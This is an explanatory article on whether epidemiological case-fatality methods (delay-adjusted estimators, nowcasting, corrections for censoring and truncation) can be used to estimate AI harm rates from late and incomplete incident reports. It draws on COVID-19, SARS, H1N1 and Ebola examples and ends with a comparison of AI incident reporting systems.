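# Estimating AI harm rates from late and incomplete incident reports: do case-fatality methods from epidemics transfer?

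## The rates in question and the delays that distort them

The case fatality risk (CFR) of a disease is the probability that a person counted as a case dies of it. Epidemiologists want to know the CFR early in an outbreak, but dividing the deaths so far by the cases so far usually underestimates it then, because many patients are still ill and some of them will die. *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (Kobayashi, Jung et al., 2020) reports that this division gave 2.5% for China's Hubei province in February 2020, while an estimate that allowed for the time between falling ill and dying gave 18%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 81%.

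People who track harm from artificial intelligence face a similar problem. One of their main sources is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI incidents that its editors compile mostly from news reports. It held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). On any given day, some harms that have happened are still unreported, and some reported harms do not yet have a final outcome. An injured person may still recover or die, and a fraud victim may still get the money back. A count made that day therefore misses both the unreported harms and the later outcomes. Epidemiologists have fairly simple corrections for these gaps, but whether they work for AI harms depends on which rate one wants to estimate and what kind of information is missing.

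### Three quantities

A *harmful event* is one occurrence in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and corresponds to a case of disease. A *severe outcome* is the later, more serious result of such an event, such as a death, a lasting injury or a large loss, and corresponds to a death from the disease. An *incident report* is a record of one or more harmful events in a database or with a regulator. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, conversations or users. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the opportunity for harm to occur.

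A hypothetical chatbot answers questions about medicines in 10 million conversations in one year. In 200 of them, the user follows a bad answer and falls ill, and 10 of those users die or suffer a lasting injury. These numbers give three different rates.

| Quantity | Calculation | Disease counterpart | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | harmful events ÷ exposure | incidence rate | 20 per million conversations |
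| Severity risk | severe outcomes ÷ harmful events | case fatality risk | 5% |
| Severe outcomes per unit of exposure | severe outcomes ÷ exposure | population mortality rate | 1 per million conversations |

The last is the product of the other two, just as total deaths in an epidemic equal the CFR times the number of cases. Epidemiologists often report all three together. For example, *Epidemiological Decoupling of COVID-19 in Pernambuco, Brazil (2020–2023)* gives separate formulas for incidence, mortality and case fatality.

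Confusing these measures can easily lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose the chatbot's developer fixes the answers that caused 100 of the milder illnesses but none of those that caused the severe ones. The event rate halves and the severity risk doubles, from 5% to 10%, although the product has become safer and no user is worse off. Now suppose instead that use doubles and nothing else changes. Severe outcomes also double, but the event rate and the severity risk stay the same. A count of deaths alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a change in safety from a change in use.

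AI harm rates resemble disease rates least in their denominators. The CDC, the US public-health agency, defines an incidence rate as new cases divided by the total time during which people were at risk and under observation. This treats ten people followed for one year as equal to one person followed for ten, an assumption that the agency's own course material says is often invalid for chronic diseases. Measures of AI exposure have the same weakness, since a mile on an empty highway counts as much as a mile downtown, and the figures are often not public. Even when they are available, they may not match the incidents being counted. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 AIID incidents involving autonomous vehicles by 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles, but the incidents came from several jurisdictions.

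The CFR has a complication of its own, because its value depends on who counts as a case. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, separate the symptomatic CFR, which covers infected people with certain symptoms, from the infection fatality risk (IFR), which covers everyone with evidence of infection. In the notation of *Using excess deaths and testing statistics to determine COVID-19 mortalities*, with $D$ for deaths, $N$ for infections, and the subscripts $c$ and $u$ for confirmed and unreported,

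$$\mathrm{CFR} = \frac{D_c}{N_c}, \qquad \mathrm{IFR} = \frac{D_c + D_u}{N_c + N_u}.$$

The CFR can be many times the IFR. Of 565 Japanese residents evacuated from Wuhan in early 2020, eight tested positive on arrival or shortly afterward. Researchers estimated from that proportion that Wuhan had confirmed only 9.2% of its infections. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the CFR among confirmed cases was about 11 times the IFR, so a CFR of 5–8% would mean an IFR of roughly 0.5–0.7%.

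Judged against these numbers, the crude 2.5% from Hubei was a better estimate of a newly infected person's chance of dying than the corrected 18%. The corrected figure was right for confirmed cases, but those were a small and unusually sick share of infected people. Lipsitch and colleagues explain that delay lowers the estimate while preferential detection of severe cases raises it, so correcting only one of these errors may move the estimate further from the risk that people care about.

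AI harm rates have the same ambiguity. The severity risk, as defined here, covers all harmful events, reported or not, so it is closer to the IFR. A database directly provides only the ratio among reported events, which is closer to the CFR. The two agree only when mild and grave events are equally likely to be reported.

### One harm, from event to database

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen she can take for back pain and takes the dose it suggests, which is far above the safe limit. On 3 March a hospital admits her with acute kidney injury (the harmful event), and on 11 June her doctors conclude that her kidneys will not recover (the severe outcome). She sues the developer, a local newspaper covers the lawsuit on 20 September, and an editor enters the case in a database on 4 October.

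The *outcome delay*, the time from the harmful event to its severe outcome, is 100 days. The *reporting delay*, the time from the harmful event to its appearance in the data, is 215 days, or 201 if measured to the newspaper article. Real delays vary widely by type of harm. Abraham and colleagues subtract the incident date from the report date and find a mean of 170 days for autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID. For deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) after 2021, the median is one day and the mean is 17, because most reports arrive almost at once and a few late ones raise the mean.

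If an analyst downloads the database on 1 August, it will include neither the injury nor its outcome, even though the injury has happened and the outcome has settled. This is *right truncation*, in which an event is missing altogether because its report has not yet arrived.

If the newspaper had instead heard of the hospital admission within days, the editor would have entered the case on 17 March. An analyst who downloaded the data on 1 May would then see a *right-censored* case, meaning that the case is in the data but the patient's outcome comes after the download date.

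Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, warn against confusing censoring with truncation. They describe every delay as running from a primary event to a secondary event. Cases still awaiting the secondary event are censored if the primary event brought them into the data, but they are missing entirely, or truncated, if cases are recorded only once the secondary event happens. In an outbreak, a clinic often reports the illness first and the death later, so the CFR problem is mostly censoring. When an AI harm becomes public through a lawsuit over a lasting injury, the problem is truncation, because the severe outcome leads to the report.

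Censoring makes the severity risk look too low because the denominator includes events whose severe outcomes are still to come. Lipsitch and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the size of the error. If deaths enter the data three weeks after their cases, and cases double every two weeks, the caseload grows by a factor of $2^{3/2} \approx 2.8$ in the meantime, so the crude ratio is too low by that factor. If the caseload is steady, the error mostly fades after the first few weeks. A *delay-adjusted estimator* removes the error by dividing the severe outcomes by only those cases whose outcomes should be known by now.

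Truncation mainly distorts the event rate. The most recent months appear to have fewer events because some reports haven't arrived yet, and a reader can mistake the dip for an improvement in safety. *Nowcasting* corrects for this by estimating how many events have already happened, including those not yet reported.

Both remedies require an estimate of how long the delays are, and truncation biases that estimate too. Early in an outbreak, people can observe only the delays short enough to have ended. Charniga and colleagues cite an analysis of COVID-19 in early 2020 in which the mean incubation period, from infection to symptoms, was 3.49 days without an adjustment for truncation and 4.69 days with it. The unadjusted figure implied a 10-day quarantine and the adjusted figure a 14-day one. Similarly, if an AI product launched six months ago, nobody can have observed a reporting delay longer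 than six months. Excluding unfinished, or censored, cases doesn't solve the problem, because it has the same effect as truncation.

### Late reports and missing ones

A report that is late will come. Many harms never produce one: the user does not connect the illness with the chatbot, or tells only a doctor, or settles with the company in private. *Reporting completeness* is the share of events that are ever reported, however long one waits. If $N$ events happen on a given date, $q$ is the reporting completeness, and $F(t)$ is the share of eventual reports that arrive within a time $t$, then the expected number in the data after that time is

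$$N \times q \times F(t).$$

Suppose 100 harmful events happen in June, 60 of them will ever reach the database, and 30 have reached it by September. A good nowcast doubles the 30 to 60. It cannot recover the other 40, however carefully $F$ is estimated, because they leave no dates from which to estimate a delay. Finding $q$ requires a second source with better coverage, such as the evacuation flights from Wuhan.

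Such a second source exists for autonomous vehicles in California, where companies must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had between zero and four incidents a month and the DMV had up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. If late reporting were the main reason for the mismatch, shifting one series in time should have brought the two much closer together. The best shift, two months, raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

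This is decent evidence that delay alone does not explain the gap, but it does not measure completeness. The two sources cover different places and kinds of event, and monthly counts of zero to four are so small that they would correlate weakly with almost any other series.

### What the corrections assume

Delay-adjusted estimators and nowcasts depend on six assumptions. These often hold well enough in epidemics for the methods to be useful, but each needs to be checked for AI harms.

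1. Analysts know the distribution of delays, and it stays the same over time. The stability is partly a matter of necessity. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, on HIV surveillance in Europe, explains that no fully non-parametric method can estimate a delay distribution that drifts arbitrarily, so the analyst has to add an assumption such as constancy. AIID records already strain it: before 2019 deepfake incidents often surfaced years after the event, against a median of one day since 2021. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the delay is independent of severity, which would fail if grave harms reached the newspapers faster, or took longer because of the courts.

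2. Reporting completeness is stable. A constant $q$ makes every count too low by the same factor and leaves the trend intact. If journalists become more interested in AI, $q$ rises, and the data show a growing harm rate even when nothing has changed for users.

3. There is a clear definition of a case. The AIID includes alleged harms and near harms, and its editors describe how hard it can be to say where one incident stops. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harm began or whether it has ended, and one could count a single event or one for each family. A delay needs a starting date, and cases like this have no obvious one.

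4. Somebody eventually observes the outcome. A hospital patient with an acute infection recovers or dies, generally within weeks. Nobody routinely follows up the user of a chatbot, and Paeth and colleagues note that some facts about an incident, including how many people it hurt, may be unattainable even for the company involved. The time limit matters as well. Lipsitch and colleagues complain that published CFRs rarely state one and suggest forms such as "the 1-month CFR of Ebola". A severity risk for financial or psychological harm would need a much longer window, and the number would depend on the choice.

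5. The severity risk is constant over the period. During an epidemic the crude ratio of deaths to cases can climb simply because deaths are catching up, and Kobayashi and colleagues caution against reading this as a more dangerous virus. The delay-adjusted ratio removes that artefact if the underlying risk stands still. When a developer changes the system halfway through, the estimate becomes an average over two products, one of which no longer exists.

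6. Cases are independent of one another. This one affects the stated uncertainty more than the estimate itself. With 10 severe outcomes among 200 independent events, a standard 95% interval for the severity risk runs from about 2% to 9%. Suppose instead that the 200 events came from 20 faulty updates, each of which hurt ten people in the same way, and that all ten severe outcomes trace back to one update. The estimate is still 5%, but it now rests on one bad update in 20, and the interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

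## Correcting a fatality ratio for deaths still to come

The *naive ratio*, deaths so far divided by cases so far, is too low while many outcomes are still to come. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009) proposed a simple correction in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*. It keeps the number of deaths the same but reduces the denominator, counting a case in full only when enough time has passed for it to have ended in death. Epidemiologists have since applied this correction to COVID-19 and Ebola.

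### From daily counts to an estimate

The method needs the number of new cases on each day, the total number of deaths, and the distribution of the outcome delay. Write $c_i$ for the number of people who fall ill on day $i$, $D_t$ for the deaths up to day $t$, and $p$ for the CFR. Write $F(s)$ for the probability that a patient who is going to die does so within $s$ days of falling ill. Of the $c_i$ people who fall ill on day $i$, about $p\,c_i$ will eventually die, and by day $t$ a share $F(t-i)$ of those deaths will have happened. Adding up over all days gives the expected number of deaths so far:

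$$E[D_t] = p\sum_{i \le t} c_i\,F(t-i).$$

Putting the observed deaths in place of the expected ones and solving for $p$ gives the estimator, in the form that Qu, Lee and Lam (2022), in *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time*, use:

$$\hat p_t = \frac{D_t}{\sum_{i \le t} c_i\,F(t-i)}.$$

The denominator weights each past case by the probability that a fatal case that began on the same day would have ended in death by now. If 40% of fatal cases end within ten days, a person who fell ill ten days ago counts as 0.4 of a case. This weight applies even to people who have already recovered, because it adjusts for the whole group that fell ill that day. Only 40% of the group's eventual deaths have happened so far, so the denominator includes only 40% of its cases.

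As a result, the method doesn't need data on recoveries, whereas methods that follow individual patients usually need to know who recovered and when. This matters for AI harms because nobody files a report when a user turns out to be fine.

Nishiura and colleagues write the same thing as a correction to the naive ratio. With $C_t$ for all cases so far, they define

$$u_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} c_i\,F(t-i)}{C_t}, \qquad \hat p_t = \frac{D_t/C_t}{u_t},$$

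and call $u_t$ the factor of underestimation. If $u_t$ is 0.25, the naive ratio shows a quarter of the true risk.

Suppose a fast-spreading AI product causes 100, 200, 400 and 800 harmful events in four successive months. Each event has a 10% risk of leading to a severe outcome. These outcomes come one, two or three months after the event, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At the end of month four, the expected counts are as follows.

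| Month | Harmful events | Months since | Weight $F$ | Weighted events | Expected severe outcomes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 1.0 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 0.8 | 160 | 16 |
| 3 | 400 | 1 | 0.5 | 200 | 20 |
| 4 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | | | 460 | 46 |

The naive ratio is 46/1,500, or 3.1%. The delay-adjusted estimate is 46/460, which recovers the true 10%.

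The naive ratio rises from 1.7% at the end of month two to 2.6% and then 3.1%, although the severity risk is constant. If events keep doubling, the ratio levels off at 3.5%. It approaches 10% only after growth stops and the pending outcomes become known.

A modest error in the assumed delay can change the estimate substantially. An analyst who assumes that every severe outcome takes exactly one month would divide by the first three months' events and get 46/700, or 6.6%. One who assumes exactly two months would get 46/300, or 15.3%. The true average is 1.7 months, so neither assumption is wildly wrong, but the second estimate is more than twice the first.

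The correction also requires the dates, so someone who knew only the totals, 1,500 events and 46 severe outcomes, could not make it. *Estimating fatality risk from individual level data*, a guide from the outbreak-analysis software project Epiverse-TRACE, points out that the risk could then lie anywhere between the naive ratio and 100%. An AI developer that published only yearly totals would leave outsiders in this position.

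All this assumes that the risk stays constant. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, the estimator was nearly unbiased from the start of the outbreak when the risk was constant, but it could show a false trend when the risk changed. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) links larger errors in such ratios to long-tailed delays.

### Where the confidence interval comes from

Nishiura and colleagues treat the deaths so far as the result of $u_tC_t$ independent trials, each with probability $p$ of ending in death. This gives a binomial likelihood:

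$$L(p) = \binom{u_tC_t}{D_t}\,p^{D_t}(1-p)^{u_tC_t-D_t}.$$

The log-likelihood is highest at $p = D_t/(u_tC_t)$, the same estimate as before. The 95% confidence interval contains every value of $p$ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum (half of 3.84, the usual 95% cut-off for a likelihood-ratio test of one parameter). For 46 severe outcomes among 460 weighted events, the interval runs from about 7.5% to 13%. The same calculation with all 1,500 events gives 2.3% to 4.0%, a narrow interval that excludes the true value.

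The binomial is a simplification, because there is no actual group of 460 events whose outcomes are all final. If one of the 400 events in month three was going to turn severe, there was a 50% chance that it had done so by the end of month four. Treating each event this way raises the standard deviation of the number of severe outcomes from 6.4 to 6.5, so the simplification makes little difference here. It matters more when the risk is close to 100%.

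A larger omission is uncertainty about the delay distribution, which the likelihood treats as exactly known. *cfr* (Gupte, Kucharski and Russell, 2025), a free package for the statistical language R, implements the method. The user supplies a delay distribution and daily counts of cases and deaths, and the package evaluates the likelihood for values of $p$ in steps of 0.01 percentage points. For the United Kingdom's COVID-19 data of 2020, it raises the estimated fatality risk from a naive 3.6% to 4.65%, with an interval of 4.62% to 4.67%. That precision seems implausible, and according to Epiverse-TRACE's *Calculating a static, delay-adjusted estimate of disease severity*, the source of this example, ignoring uncertainty about the delay probably makes the interval too narrow.

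In *Delay-Adjusted Age-Specific COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates in a High Testing Setting*, Shim (2021) estimated a CFR of 1.97% for South Korea up to February 2021, with an interval of 1.94% to 2.00%. Shim calculated the interval by drawing the mean delay 1,000 times from a normal distribution centred on 11.5 days, with a standard deviation of one day. The interval includes uncertainty about the delay but not random variation in the number of deaths. With 1,562 deaths, that variation alone would widen the interval to roughly 1.87% to 2.07%. A realistic interval has to include both, for example by drawing a new delay distribution and a new number of deaths in each simulation.

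### A shortcut for steady growth

When cases grow exponentially at a constant rate $r$, analysts can find the correction without daily counts. The number of new cases $s$ days ago was smaller than today's by a factor of $e^{-rs}$, and today's deaths come from those earlier, smaller groups. The factor of underestimation is therefore the average of $e^{-rs}$ over the delay distribution, whose density is $f$. For a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that epidemiologists often use for delays, this average has a simple form:

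$$u = \int_0^\infty e^{-rs} f(s)\,ds = (1+rTv^2)^{-1/v^2}.$$

Here $T$ is the mean delay and $v$ is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Nishiura and colleagues give the integral, and Shim states the gamma version.

Suppose use of an AI product doubles every eight months and harmful events grow at the same rate. Then $r = \ln 2/8 \approx 0.087$ per month. If severe outcomes take six months on average and $v = 1$, then $rT \approx 0.52$ and $u = 1/1.52 \approx 0.66$. A naive severity risk of 5% would correspond to a true risk of about 7.6%.

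This correction is moderate, but AI harms that end in court or in slow financial loss may take much longer than six months. The table below gives $u$ for the same growth rate and other delays.

| Mean outcome delay | $v=0$ (every delay equal) | $v=1$ | $v=2$ (very uneven delays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 12 months | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 24 months | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

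The first column matches the rule of thumb from Lipsitch and colleagues, which assumes every delay is the same length. Uneven delays make the error smaller, because many outcomes then come quickly and only a few come very late. So the mean alone is a poor guide when delays are long. With a mean of two years, the naive ratio could be anywhere from an eighth of the true risk to more than half of it, depending on how much the delays vary.

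The shortcut works only if growth has been steady for much longer than the typical delay. In the four-month example, events double every month, which gives a long-run $u$ of 0.35. Dividing the naive 3.1% by 0.35 gives 8.8% rather than 10%, because the product is too new to have all the older events that the long-run value assumes. If growth has recently slowed, the shortcut overestimates the risk. An analyst who has the monthly counts should use them instead of the shortcut.

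### How it did in real outbreaks

Nishiura and colleagues first tried the method on the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Hong Kong, where 302 of 1,755 patients (17.2%) were known to have died by the end. They used the growth shortcut with a mean delay of 35.9 days and $v=1$. From the data up to 27 March, they estimated 18.1%, with an interval from 10.5% to 28.1%. The estimates for the first days were too high, but the later intervals contained the final value.

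This is a good result, and it shows that the arithmetic works when the delay is right. But the test favored the method because it used a delay taken from published research. Officials in March 2003 could hardly have known that deaths would take five weeks on average.

The ratio for H1N1 swine flu was harder to estimate because there were so few deaths. By 1 May 2009 the United States had 399 confirmed cases and two deaths, a naive ratio of 0.50%. Assuming a mean delay of nine days, based on earlier H1N1 data, the adjusted CFR was 1.23%, with an interval from 0.21% to 3.76%. When Nishiura and colleagues varied the mean delay from 6 to 14 days, along with its spread, the point estimate ranged from 0.81% to 4.48%.

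In Canada, four of 2,978 confirmed patients had died by 10 June. The adjustment raised the CFR only from 0.13% to 0.18%, and other delay distributions gave between 0.16% and 0.22%. Most of the American cases were very recent, so the American estimate depended heavily on the assumed delay. More of the Canadian cases were old enough for their outcomes to be known, whatever the exact delay.

The Canadian estimate had a different weakness because 974 of the cases had no date of onset. Nishiura and colleagues computed $u$ from the other 2,004 and thought that most of the undated patients had probably fallen ill recently, which would make the estimate too low. AI incident reports that don't date the harm would cause the same error if recent events were the most likely to lack a date.

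The adjusted American estimate of 1.23%, like the corrected 18% for Hubei, applied only to confirmed cases. *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* later estimated that 1.8 to 5.7 million people had had symptoms by late July and that about 800 had died. This gives a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.04% per person with symptoms, at least 25 times lower than 1.23%.

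The cruise ship Diamond Princess, which Japan quarantined in February 2020, offered a rare chance to avoid this problem. Health workers carried out 3,063 tests among the 3,711 people on board. By 20 February they had confirmed 619 infections, 318 of them in people without symptoms, and seven people from the ship had died. Russell, Hellewell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, could therefore estimate the IFR as well as the CFR. They took the delay from patients in Wuhan, with a mean of 13 days after adjusting for truncation. They estimated an IFR of 1.3% (interval 0.38% to 3.6%) and a CFR among people with symptoms of 2.6% (0.89% to 6.7%).

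Russell and colleagues then used the ship to correct the figures from China. The naive ratios for each age group in China implied about 15 deaths on board, roughly twice as many as had occurred. Scaling the Chinese ratio of 2.3% down accordingly gave a CFR of about 1.2% and an IFR of about 0.6%. An AI developer could make a similar correction using a small group of users whose harms it records completely, if those users resemble the rest.

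The ship's final count was 13 deaths among 712 infected people, or 1.8% (Tokuda, Sakihama and colleagues, 2020, *COVID‐19 outbreak on the Diamond Princess Cruise Ship in February 2020*). This is well inside the interval for the IFR, though about 40% above the point estimate.

The early estimate for people aged 70 and over was less accurate. Russell and colleagues put their IFR at 6.4%, with an interval from 2.6% to 13%, whereas *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic* gives 11 deaths among 330 infections, or 3.3%. (A few of the dead have no recorded age, so the true figure may be slightly higher.) The gap seems to come from leaving people without symptoms out of the denominator, and probably not from the delay correction. Seven deaths and a risk of 6.4% imply a denominator of about 109 infections, close to the 124 people over 70 who had symptoms and far below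 the number infected. This omission would double the estimated risk however well one handled the delay.

### Few deaths, unstable estimates

The American swine flu estimate was based on two deaths. One more would have raised it from 1.23% to about 1.8%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.6%. When the risk is low, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{D}$ of the estimate, where $D$ is the number of deaths. That is 10% of the estimate with 100 deaths and about 70% with two. Adjusting for delay doesn't reduce this error, since it adds no deaths to the data.

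Suppose the product in the four-month example were smaller, with 65 harmful events in total instead of 1,500, but the same growth, delays and 10% severity risk. These count as only 20 weighted events. The expected number of severe outcomes is two, and there is about a one in eight chance of none.

| Severe outcomes | Weighted events | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 460 | 10% | 7.5% to 13% |
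| 5 | 50 | 10% | 3.7% to 20% |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 1.7% to 28% |

AI incident data often fall nearer the bottom of this table than the top. If four of the 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues counted had led to a severe outcome, the interval would run from about 3% to 22%, even with no delay to correct for.

When nobody has died yet, the estimate is zero, which is obviously not a safe conclusion. Nishiura and colleagues instead work out the highest risk that would still be reasonably compatible with seeing no deaths. The chance of none among $u_tC_t$ trials is $(1-p)^{u_tC_t}$, and setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

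$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/(u_tC_t)}.$$

Canada had 91 confirmed swine flu cases and no deaths by 24 April 2009. Cases were growing by about 30% a day, so the 91 counted as only about 16 after weighting, and the upper bound on the fatality ratio was 16.8%. Treating all 91 outcomes as known would have given 3.2%, which is far more reassuring than the data justified. For an AI product with 100 harmful events, no severe outcomes and the earlier $u$ of 0.66, the bound is about 4.5% instead of 3.0%. Developers and regulators could use this calculation soon after a launch, when a record with no severe outcomes is most tempting to cite but provides the least evidence of safety.

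The 1976 Ebola outbreak in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows that the method can work well but can also fail. In the first 30 days there were 135 cases and 64 deaths, a naive ratio of 47%. Epiverse-TRACE's *Estimation of outbreak severity* reports an adjusted estimate of 95%, with an interval from 88% to 99%. By the end of the outbreak, 95.5% of patients had died, very close to the early adjusted estimate.

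One week later the same approach produced no estimate. The count had reached 182 cases and 131 deaths, or 72%, and the factor $u$ was 0.69. Dividing 72% by 0.69 gives 104%, which is impossible, so the package returns a missing value. The formula treated only 126 cases as settled, fewer than the 131 deaths. The delay distribution came from a 2018 outbreak, and patients in 1976 may have died a little faster, although chance could also explain the gap. A likelihood that treated each case separately would not fail this way, because deaths can never exceed the actual number of cases. Epiverse-TRACE also removed a normal approximation from *cfr* in September 2024 because it was unstable on this Ebola example.

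The adjusted estimate is usually least stable at the very beginning. Shim found that the adjusted CFR in South Korea was highly unstable in February 2020, when cases and deaths rose at about the same time. Almost none of the cases were old enough to add much to the denominator, so a handful of deaths was divided by a very small number. The first few severe outcomes from a new AI product would make its estimated harm rate unstable in the same way, particularly if reporters discovered the product's harms through those outcomes.

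### Estimating the delay and the risk together

All of these estimates used a delay distribution from somewhere else, such as an earlier outbreak or another city. For a new kind of AI harm, there may be no such distribution to use. *Improving case fatality ratio estimates in ongoing pandemics* (Farooq, Sjödin and colleagues, 2025, *Scientific Reports*) describes a distributed-delay method that estimates the delay and the CFR together, using only the daily numbers of cases and deaths.

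The user chooses only the general shape of the delay distribution, for example lognormal, which is skewed like the gamma. A computer then tries a CFR, a mean delay and a standard deviation, calculates the deaths they would produce each day, and compares these with the actual deaths. It repeats this for thousands of combinations, moving toward better fits, until it finds the one with the smallest squared error. The estimates depend on how the death curve differs from the case curve. If the death curve peaks nine days later and is lower and wider, the shift and widening show the delay, and the relative size of the curves shows the CFR.

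Farooq and colleagues tested the method on simulated deaths generated from South Korea's case counts of spring 2020, with a true CFR of 10% and a mean delay of 8.6 days. From day 56, its estimate stayed within 5% of the true value (between 9.5% and 10.5%). The naive ratio took until day 86. A simpler correction, which divides the deaths by the cases of 14 days earlier, took until day 66 and was much too high while the outbreak was growing. Across the other simulations, the new method settled 7 to 45 days before the naive ratio.

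The comparison with the 14-day correction is less impressive than it looks, because the true mean delay was 8.6 days and the correction assumed 14. When Farooq and colleagues set the true mean to 14 days, their method no longer settled earlier. Still, even with the right mean, a fixed lag overcorrects during growth because it ignores the deaths that come early, as the first column of the growth table shows. *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time* (Ge and Sun, 2020) compared the naive ratio, a fixed lag and a full delay distribution in a simulated epidemic with a true risk of 3%. All three were biased early on, and the full distribution came closest.

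Farooq and colleagues also applied their method to COVID-19 in 34 countries. Its estimates from day 30 after the first death were generally closer to those from day 100 than the two simpler methods' estimates were. They did not test it directly against the method of Nishiura and colleagues, and they concede that the older method may give good estimates sooner if the right delay is available. They report point estimates without confidence intervals and treat the CFR as constant. Their method is therefore mainly an improvement when the delay is unknown.

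Steady exponential growth gives the method the least information, because harmful events and severe outcomes grow at the same rate and there are no peaks to line up. Suppose that harmful events again number 100, 200, 400 and 800 in successive months. If the severity risk is 5% and every severe outcome takes one month, there will be 10 severe outcomes in month three and 20 in month four. If the risk is 10% and every outcome takes two months, there will also be 10 and 20. Only month two differs, with five outcomes in the first case and none in the second, and in real data a difference that small could easily be chance.

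Farooq and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, although their simulations still gave reasonable estimates during growth. Thomas and Marks (2021), in *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*, had earlier estimated a single fixed lag together with the CFR and found that the two estimates became reliably stable only after exponential growth had ended. An epidemic usually stops growing within months, but use of an AI product can keep growing for years. During that time, analysts cannot tell a low risk with quick outcomes from a high risk with slow ones using totals alone. They need at least some individual cases with dates for both the harm and its outcome.

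A delay estimated in one place may be wrong for another. Farooq and colleagues found that European Union countries with a higher CFR tended to have a shorter time from case to death (a correlation of about −0.5). Where the CFR was above 10%, the average delay was generally under seven days. One plausible reason is that some countries mostly tested people who were already gravely ill. These patients died soon after entering the data, and the milder cases that would have lowered the CFR never appeared. If one AI incident database records harms within days and another records them only when a victim is close to a severe outcome, their outcome delays will differ for the same reason, and an analyst who uses the delay from one to correct the other will get the wrong severity risk.

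## What AI incident systems record, and when

Correcting harm rates for delays requires the dates of harmful events, severe outcomes and reports, but few AI reporting systems publish all three. Their designers mostly had aims other than estimating rates, such as helping engineers learn from failures or warning regulators of a defect.

Volunteers and researchers compile some AI incident databases from the news. Regulators of roads and medical devices require companies to report accidents, some of which now involve AI. A few reporting laws were written specifically for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York adopted one that December. Some developers also publish incident reports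 voluntarily.

The table below describes the main systems as of late 2026. The row for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives the reporting rule for the 2019–2025 collision reports that Abraham and colleagues compared with the AIID.

| System | What triggers a report | Who files | Deadline | Updates | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | News of an alleged harm or near harm | Anyone; editors select | None | Editors add later articles | Incident date and article dates |
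| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News coverage | Nobody; software collects articles | None | Software adds later articles | Entry date and article dates |
| AIAAIC | News or a public submission | Anyone; editors select | None | Editors revise entries | Mostly the year |
| NHTSA, graver crashes | Death, hospital trip, air bag and others | Named manufacturers and operators | 5 days from notice | Monthly, if the company learns something new | Month and year |
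| NHTSA, minor crashes | Property damage, automated driving only | Same | 15th of the month after notice | None required | Month and year |
| California DMV | Any damage, injury or death | Companies testing autonomous vehicles | 10 days from the collision | No routine follow-up | Full reports with exact dates |
| FDA device reports | Death, serious injury, some malfunctions | Manufacturers; also hospitals | Usually 30 days from awareness for manufacturers | Within 30 days of new information | Dates of event and receipt |
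| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | The system's provider | 2 to 15 days from awareness | Provider completes the first report later | No public register |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Serious incident with one of the most capable models | Developers who signed | 2 to 15 days from awareness | At least every 4 weeks until resolved | No public register |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in danger | No fixed schedule | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |
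| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | No fixed schedule | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI's voluntary reports | Model misbehavior that staff choose to disclose | OpenAI | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | An early notice may come first | Individual reports |

### Databases built from the news

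The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups articles about the same harm under one incident. Its *OpenAI models* page, for example, has six reports under a Chinese surveillance campaign called Peer Review. An analyst can therefore count the harm once and take the earliest article as the first report.

The incident date is less reliable. The editors dated the Peer Review campaign 21 February 2025, the day OpenAI published its findings about it. The campaign must have begun earlier, since OpenAI had already found evidence of it. Subtracting the incident date from the date of the first article therefore gives a delay of about zero, though the real delay may have been months. If many incidents are dated this way, reporting will look faster than it is, and a nowcast will add too few missing events.

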